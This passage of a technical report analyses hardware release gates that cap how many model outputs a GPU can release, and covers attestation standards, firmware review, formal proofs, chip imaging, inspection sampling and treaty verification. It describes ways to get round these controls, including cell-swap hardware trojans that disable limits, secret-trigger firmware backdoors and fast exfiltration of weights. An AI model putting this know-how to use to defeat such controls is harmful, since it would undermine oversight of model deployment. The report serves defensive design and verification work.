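The owner cannot take back a key after delivering it. If someone compromises the firmware an hour later, the decrypted weights are already in GPU memory. At the 10 GB/s measured on Blackwell's path to the virtual machine, an attacker could copy out a 1 TB model in less than two minutes, so attesting the GPU again every hour would not prevent the theft. Even if the owner encrypted each machine's copy of the weights under a different key, a leak of one decrypted copy would expose the whole model.

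The owner could also require the gate to erase the weights unless it receives a new permission every hour. This would limit how long an operator could keep using a GPU after the owner learned of a flaw or NVIDIA revoked the GPU's certificate, but only if the gate is uncompromised, because malicious firmware would not enforce the deadline.

Small grants protect log-probabilities better than a key protects the weights, because an owner that becomes suspicious can stop issuing grants. The GPU can then release at most ten more protected responses. If the firmware is malicious, this limit holds only for the protected buffer, and only if fixed circuits also count the outgoing bytes.

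### Standards for accelerator attestation

Das defines no new EAT claims and gives only examples of what a future standard could contain. Several other documents describe formats that could carry evidence about a release gate. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines a format in which a GPU or network card proves its identity, firmware state and configuration to the virtual machine that will use it. Ned Smith's *Call for adoption* (2026) asked the working group to adopt the draft by 11 September. The group did so, and a working-group version has replaced the original.

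The Measured Component format describes anything whose state a device can sample, and usually hash, such as firmware in flash memory or a value in a processor register. It would suit the gate's on-off setting or a hash of its policy.

| Subject | Latest status found |
|---|---|
| Signed attestation tokens (EAT) | RFC 9711, April 2025 |
| Measured components | Working-group draft in April 2026, then RFC 10013 in July |
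| Evidence from assigned devices | Adopted by the working group in September 2026 |
| Format for a verifier's results | Working-group draft |
| Format for reference values | Working-group draft |
| Conversion of SPDM measurements for verifiers | Working-group draft |
| Epoch Markers | Working-group draft |
| Combined CPU and GPU results | Individual draft, version 02, July 2026 |
| Das's illustrative release-control claims | Individual draft, version 03, September 2026 |

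For the combined CPU and GPU format, Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not exchange confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, and that nobody adds a GPU after attestation. A large model spread over eight GPUs breaks the first assumption, so its owner would need a different profile.

The working group's charter also excludes formats for appraisal policies, the rules a verifier uses to judge evidence. Even if the group standardised a claim for release control, each owner or its verifier would still have to decide which firmware to accept as a working gate.

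### Why a receipt cannot stop a release

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual draft at version 02 since July, proposes a signed record for each inference. The receipt ties the model's identity and hashes of the input and output to information about the platform's attestation. Tsyrulnikov classes the receipt as evidence, not a verdict, so a verifier must still judge the attestation it refers to. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, cautions that a public key carried inside a receipt can show that the contents are intact but not who issued it, so the verifier has to obtain the issuer's key separately.

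Suppose a compromised server sends the partner a 101st response. If it also issues a receipt, the owner has an accurate record of a release that should not have happened. If it withholds the receipt, a gap in the sequence numbers may alert the owner, unless the server never assigned that response a number. Either way, the partner has the log-probabilities. Das makes the same point about a related draft that records an action and the authority claimed for it. The record can be complete and correct even though the action was unauthorised.

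A gate could make receipts more useful by saving each one in the same write that raises the count, before any data leaves. The owner could then compare 100 receipts with a count of 100, but the gate itself would still have to block response 101.

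## Checking the firmware and the chip independently

A verifier that finds a matching hash knows which firmware a GPU loaded. Somebody other than NVIDIA still has to read or test that firmware to learn whether it really stops at 100 responses, and somebody has to examine the chip to learn whether it runs the firmware as written. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four steps that apply to every layer, from the application down to the hardware. The supplier discloses the design, the verifier confirms that the disclosed design is the one in use, experts search it for flaws, and someone repairs the flaws or works around them. The study is a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and it marks nearly all the hardware steps as technically ambitious.

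How thoroughly an outsider can check the firmware and the chip depends on who the outsider is. A model owner that buys many GPUs may be able to negotiate access to source code, and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and publish a verdict. A rival state must assume that the chip designer, the foundry and the cloud operator might all be colluding against it. Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said this threat differs from those they usually study.

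### Reviewing source code in confidence

Vendors treat GPU firmware as a trade secret, so a review would probably take place on the vendor's premises or on an isolated computer that prevents copying. For a release gate, the reviewer would need to see the counting code, the code that sets the copy engines' permissions, and every command handler that could overwrite either. The H100's driver can send 1,588 types of command, so the reviewer might have to read much of the GSP's firmware. If the gate ran on its own isolated core, the reviewer would have far less code to read.

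Petrie and Aarne expect firmware on a proprietary chip to be harder to audit than code on a dedicated processor. They also warn that spreading the controls throughout an accelerator would make outside audits difficult, and suggest keeping the controls in separate blocks whose design the manufacturer could publish.

Publishing the code would let many more people look for flaws, but Baker and colleagues point out that it could also help someone trying to cheat, especially if the vendor has no time to fix the flaws that are found. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. Secrecy seems more useful for tamper sensors than for a counter, because everyone already knows what a counter is supposed to do.

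### Matching the source to the running firmware

A reviewer approves source code, but the GPU runs a compiled image. With a reproducible build, the reviewer can compile the source with the same tools and settings as the vendor and get the same image, byte for byte. If its hash matches the one in the attestation report, the GPU loaded the code that the reviewer read. The vendor adds its signature separately, so the reviewer never needs the signing key.

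The comparison can fail even when the source is identical, because a compiler that records the build time or processes files in a different order produces a different hash. The vendor would have to remove these variations and give the reviewer the exact compiler it used. The reviewer would then have to trust the compiler too, because a malicious one could insert a backdoor that does not appear in the source. Baker and colleagues include a secure compiler among their requirements for this reason.

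A similar problem arises when the chip starts. The first stage of firmware reports its own hash, so a malicious version could report the hash of the legitimate one. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier may have to strip away the chip's layers and read the memory that stores this code, which is a good reason to keep the first stage small.

### Keeping a public record of releases

The public update log described earlier would make it harder for a vendor to send one customer an unreviewed version. Such a log is usually a tree of hashes. The log's operator hashes each entry, then keeps combining the hashes in pairs until a single root hash represents the whole list. Changing or removing an old entry would change the root.

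The tree also keeps proofs short. Proving that a release is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000). At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, which a GPU's control processor could easily check before accepting an update.

The log's operator could still show different lists to different people. Independent witnesses can prevent this if they sign each root they see and devices accept only roots with enough signatures. If the log contains only hashes, outsiders learn that a release exists but cannot examine it, so the vendor also has to publish the image or give it to a reviewer.

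### Caliptra, the Open Compute Project and Apple

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Chipmakers can build it into larger processors, where it measures the first firmware to load and supports attestation. Anyone can read its circuit description and firmware, but the rest of the processor can stay closed, including the wiring around the block and the process that loads secrets into its fuses. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, so a verifier that has checked it must also confirm that the chip depends on it. On a GPU, a genuine Caliptra block could correctly measure a gate that the copy engines can bypass.

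The Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data-centre hardware, launched a firmware-review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. A device maker hires an approved security firm, which examines the firmware and issues a short signed report. Outsiders can see the hash of the reviewed firmware and a summary of its remaining flaws, but only the maker and the reviewer see the source code and the detailed findings. A model owner could compare the published hash with the one in a GPU's attestation report, although it would be relying on a reviewer that the vendor pays.

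Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a server system introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, goes further with its releases. Apple publishes the software image of each production version and records its measurement in a public log. A customer's device sends data only to servers that prove they are running a logged version. Researchers can run the software in a virtual environment on a Mac, but Apple releases most of it only as compiled code, with source for selected security components, and doesn't publish the design of the servers' chips. Because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, it can coordinate these steps more easily than a GPU vendor, a cloud operator and a model owner could.

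### Proving a small gate correct

Reviewers can miss mistakes, particularly in code where the order of events matters. Formal verification replaces some of their judgement with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in every possible case. The work is slow and becomes very hard for large programs. Baker and colleagues contrast Linux, which has millions of lines of code and more than 1,000 vulnerabilities found in recent years, with hypervisors (programs that separate virtual machines) that have only tens of thousands of lines. They also cite seL4, an operating system whose formal proof was published in 2009, and expect AI tools to make such proofs cheaper.

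The core of a release gate could be much smaller than any of these. Let *A* be the allowance that the model owner has signed, *r* the number of reservations the gate has saved, and *s* the number of releases it has begun. The property to prove is

*s* ≤ *r* ≤ *A*.

It holds at the start, when *r* and *s* are both zero. The proof then checks every step the gate can take:

- A reservation adds one to *r*, and the gate makes it only if *r* is below *A*.
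- A release adds one to *s* and uses up an open reservation, so *s* cannot overtake *r*.
- A crash closes any open reservation and leaves *r* and *s* as they were.
- A further grant from the owner raises *A*.

Each step preserves the property, so with *A* at 100 the gate can never begin a 101st release. Reservations must be atomic, because if two requests could both read *r* as 99 before either changed it, the gate would make 101 reservations.

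The proof assumes that storage returns the latest value of *r*, that no data leaves except through the release step, and that the compiler and the chip carry out the program correctly. A proof of this kind might well have succeeded for the iPhone 5c's passcode counter, because Skorobogatov's attack broke only the assumption about storage. Formal proof seems worthwhile for the counting code, but the more doubtful assumptions are about the hardware.

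### Comparing a chip with its design

A digital chip begins as text in a hardware description language. Software turns the text into a list of logic gates and connections, and then into a layout, the geometric plan from which the foundry manufactures the chip. A reviewer who has read the text must still confirm that the layout came from it. They can run the conversion again, but Baker and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and the result may differ each time. Alternatively, they can work backwards from the layout to recover the circuit.

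The finished chip also has to match the layout. Many chips contain a self-test circuit that applies a set of inputs and compresses the responses into a short signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that an altered circuit can produce the same signature as an unaltered one, because many responses share each signature. With a 32-bit signature, a random change would have about a one in four billion chance of going undetected, but an attacker can search for a change that does. Whoever alters the chip during manufacture can also alter circuits added to detect alterations.

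Imaging checks a chip without relying on the chip's own output. Technicians grind or etch the chip to expose its circuits, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout, which destroys the chip in the process. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method on chips from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). One group changed some of the standard cells, the ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip, and a second group tried to find the changes. The second group missed changes only on the 28 nm chip, which also caused most of the false alarms.

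In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker suggested that machine learning could probably find the changes his team had missed. A later study he worked on gives less reason for optimism. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) asked whether poor images had caused the misses or whether some cells look alike. They combined 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise and located the vias (tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots). They then scored how well the vias matched in every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, with 1 meaning that all the vias match.

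| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 | Detection of swaps among the ten most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | Almost none missed, except for the identical pair |
| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0 | About 20% or fewer missed for eight pairs, about 50% for the other two |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Identical pair missed, mixed results for the rest |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Very high miss rates for five pairs, much better for the rest |

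The new method detected every change in the original experiment and gave fewer false alarms for three of the four chips. But the original team had chosen its swaps at random. An attacker who knew the cell library could swap cells that look identical in the images, and better software could not detect that change from the images.

Most of the lookalikes are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Dorschel and colleagues used these lookalikes to alter the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They checked the designs in simulation and did not manufacture them. In a release gate, an attacker might similarly target the signal that indicates the allowance is exhausted.

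As a defence, designers can leave the lookalike cells out of security-critical circuits. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on area or speed. Microscope techniques that reveal differences in the silicon's chemical treatment could also tell some lookalike pairs apart, but applying them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive. Even the 28 nm process is several generations older than the one used for an H100, so miss rates on a current GPU may be higher than these.

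### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can photograph circuits through the back of a working chip, but with limited resolution. The smallest detail a lens can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by twice the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,100 nm, and an ordinary lens in air has a numerical aperture below 1, so details smaller than about 550 nm blur together. Pressing a silicon lens against the chip might lower this limit to around 200 nm, which could reveal an extra block of circuits but not one cell swapped for another.

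X-rays can resolve finer details than infrared, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that no known non-destructive technique can image an advanced chip with tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. It could therefore be useful to check every GPU for crude changes with infrared and to image a sample destructively.

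### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction *p* of a large fleet, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random. If they always recognise an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. When a fleet of known size has only a few altered chips, the calculation has to account for the chips inspectors have already removed. If *k* of *N* chips are altered and inspectors check *n*, the chance of missing every altered chip is C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

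| Situation | Chips needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% of a large fleet altered | 299 |
| The same, but inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine | 598 |
| 10 chips altered in 10,000 | 2,588 |
| 1 chip altered in 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Every chip altered, and the change is visible | 1 |
| Every chip altered, and the change is invisible | No number is enough |

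At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, destroying 300 would cost $9 million. Destroying 2,600 would cost $78 million and use up a quarter of the fleet.

The last two rows describe a change to the shared design, which every chip inherits. Sampling more chips hardly helps here, because they all look the same and inspectors who misread one will probably misread them all. The money is better spent on examining a few chips very thoroughly.

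Inspecting chips faster may make sampling less effective. A chip can have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by grinding each of many copies down to a different layer. This works well for a change that every chip shares. But if an attacker has altered one layer in only 1% of the chips, and inspectors examine one of the 100 layers in each chip, they would need a sample of about 30,000 chips. Concentrating on the gate, the key storage and the circuits that connect them to the exits would be more practical, and Baker and colleagues also suggest limiting scans to particular components.

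If 300 GPUs sampled from a fleet of 10,000 pass inspection, nearly 100 altered GPUs could still remain. Harack and colleagues accept that sampling works when a cheat has to modify a lot of hardware, but not when a single modified chip can expose everything inside a trust boundary. The second case applies to a release gate, because a cloud operator who knew which GPU was altered could send the partner's requests to it. Giving every GPU its own keys and small grants would limit the damage, unless the alteration also opened a route around the gate.

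The inspectors must also choose the chips themselves from the fleet that will run the model, because a vendor that knew which customer would inspect its GPUs could send the altered ones to other customers.

### A black-box acceptance test

A model owner can test the gate's behaviour without seeing its source code or opening the chip. The tester needs administrator access to the host, the ability to run hostile programs on the GPU, and test keys for both the owner and the partner. The tester sets an allowance of 100 and uses a small model whose log-probabilities it already knows, so it can recognise them wherever they appear.

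The cases below build on the attacks Das describes, which include restarting a process, running forked copies of it and restoring a snapshot. His Python program already passes several of these cases in software. On a GPU, the tester would also attack the storage, the power supply and the exits.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Asks for 101 log-probability responses | 100 arrive, the next is refused, and ordinary answers continue | Requests that the gate wrongly treats as ordinary |
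| Replay | Presents the authority for release 100 again, before and after a restart | No new data leaves and the count does not change | Authorities the gate forgets after much longer use |
| Restored state | Copies all reachable storage at 20, continues to 100, restores the copy and restarts | The gate refuses, or reports an invalid record | Storage that the tester could not copy |
| Simultaneous requests | Sends many requests at once when one unit remains | Exactly one succeeds | A rare error in timing |
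| Power loss | Cuts power at many points during a release | No unit pays for two different responses, though some units may be lost | Moments that no cut happened to hit |
| Stale epoch | Obtains an authority, advances the security epoch, then uses it | The gate refuses | Delay in stopping a stream that has already begun |
| Egress | Tries to send known values through each of the 14 paths found on the H100 | Nothing leaves the disabled paths, the gated path requires an authority, and leaks elsewhere stay below a stated rate | Any path missing from the inventory |

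The tester should repeat the simultaneous requests many times, because an error might appear only when two requests arrive within a microsecond of each other. If 10,000 attempts produce no extra release, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That would be low enough in the partner's case, because each attempt uses up a unit of allowance. The partner could try only 100 times and would expect to gain at most 0.03 extra responses.

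Power-loss tests need more careful timing. Suppose a faulty gate is vulnerable for 2 milliseconds during a 10-second response. Random power cuts would hit that window once in 5,000 attempts on average, so the tester would need about 15,000 restarts for a 95% chance of finding the fault. At one restart a minute, this would take more than ten days. The tester would probably find the fault much sooner by watching the storage chip's activity and cutting the power just before, during and after each write.

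The test also needs to be checked. A vendor could supply a deliberately broken gate, such as one that releases before counting, to confirm that the tester notices. The vendor would have to lock that firmware to a few named test devices, because a signed gate that does not count would be valuable to any attacker.

These tests are designed to find mistakes, so passing them is only weak evidence that there is no deliberate backdoor. If the gate opened whenever a request contained a secret 128-bit number, a tester making a billion guesses per second would need about 10²² years to try every possible number. Firmware could also behave differently when it detects the test model.

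Imaging and black-box testing can each catch some changes that the other misses. Swapping a buffer for an inverter may not show up in an image, but if the swap disabled the limit, the exhaustion test would expose it at once. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program would reveal their alteration to the processor by using a protected resource. Hiding the change behind a secret trigger would require altering many more cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

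### Verification between rival states

A company may accept a reputable auditor's word, but Harack and colleagues consider treaties on AI development and deployment between states that cannot rely on each other's companies or on any auditor those companies choose. They call the state that must demonstrate compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. A promise to release no more than 100 responses would raise many of the same difficulties as these treaties.

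One proposal is for the two sides to develop the verification hardware and software together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or to develop them in public and pay people who find flaws. Both sides could then read the code before it runs. If one side needs to hide part of its code or data, such as the content of some tests, it would first publish a cryptographic commitment to the hidden part.

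Inspectors would examine the data centre before it starts work and return when the operator changes equipment, when the Verifier demands a visit, and at random times. Seals, cameras and other sensors would watch for tampering between visits without recording what the chips compute. Devices could also answer cryptographic challenges every few seconds, leaving little time to remove and modify one unnoticed.

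Harack and colleagues would use a second data centre, in neutral territory, to check the computations without exposing them. The Prover's own data centre would produce a stream of commitments to the data passing between its machines. The Prover would later send the matching data, encrypted, to the neutral site, where software that both sides had approved would check it against the commitments and report only whether the rules were followed. For a release limit, the software could count the log-probability responses in the data. Like MIRI's system, it could detect a 101st response but not prevent it.

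Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. They concede that a Prover might hide information in digits that look meaningless, such as the last bits of a timestamp. They also concede that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be able to withstand serious attacks by a capable state.

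The strongest objection is that if one side designs and manufactures the accelerator, the other has no reason to believe anything the chip reports. Harack and colleagues largely accept this objection for finished advanced chips. Joint supervision of design and manufacture could answer it, but might reveal the trade secrets of firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and their governments would probably resist.

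Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about checking a chip from an untrusted designer. They would scan random samples and require a way to revoke the designer's keys, so that the designer could not sign a malicious update. They would also reject the designer's reference values; the two sides could instead simulate a correct startup together and record the measurements it produces. All of this still depends on whether inspectors can recognise an altered circuit.

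Both groups also consider moving the trusted part off the accelerator, to a simpler chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. Making this chip with an older process would make it slower but easier to image. The cable taps in MIRI's proposal apply the same reasoning to even simpler parts. A simpler chip used as a release gate would share the main weakness of the FlexHEG interlock, which is that valid tokens could still carry hidden log-probabilities.

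If the two sides cannot agree even on a simple device, Harack and colleagues suggest that each install its own and that a party both find credible supply a third. All three would compute commitments to the same traffic, and any mismatch would raise an alarm. A release gate could use the same arrangement, much like the three-processor version of FlexHEG's Guarantee Processor, provided that the data could not bypass all three devices.
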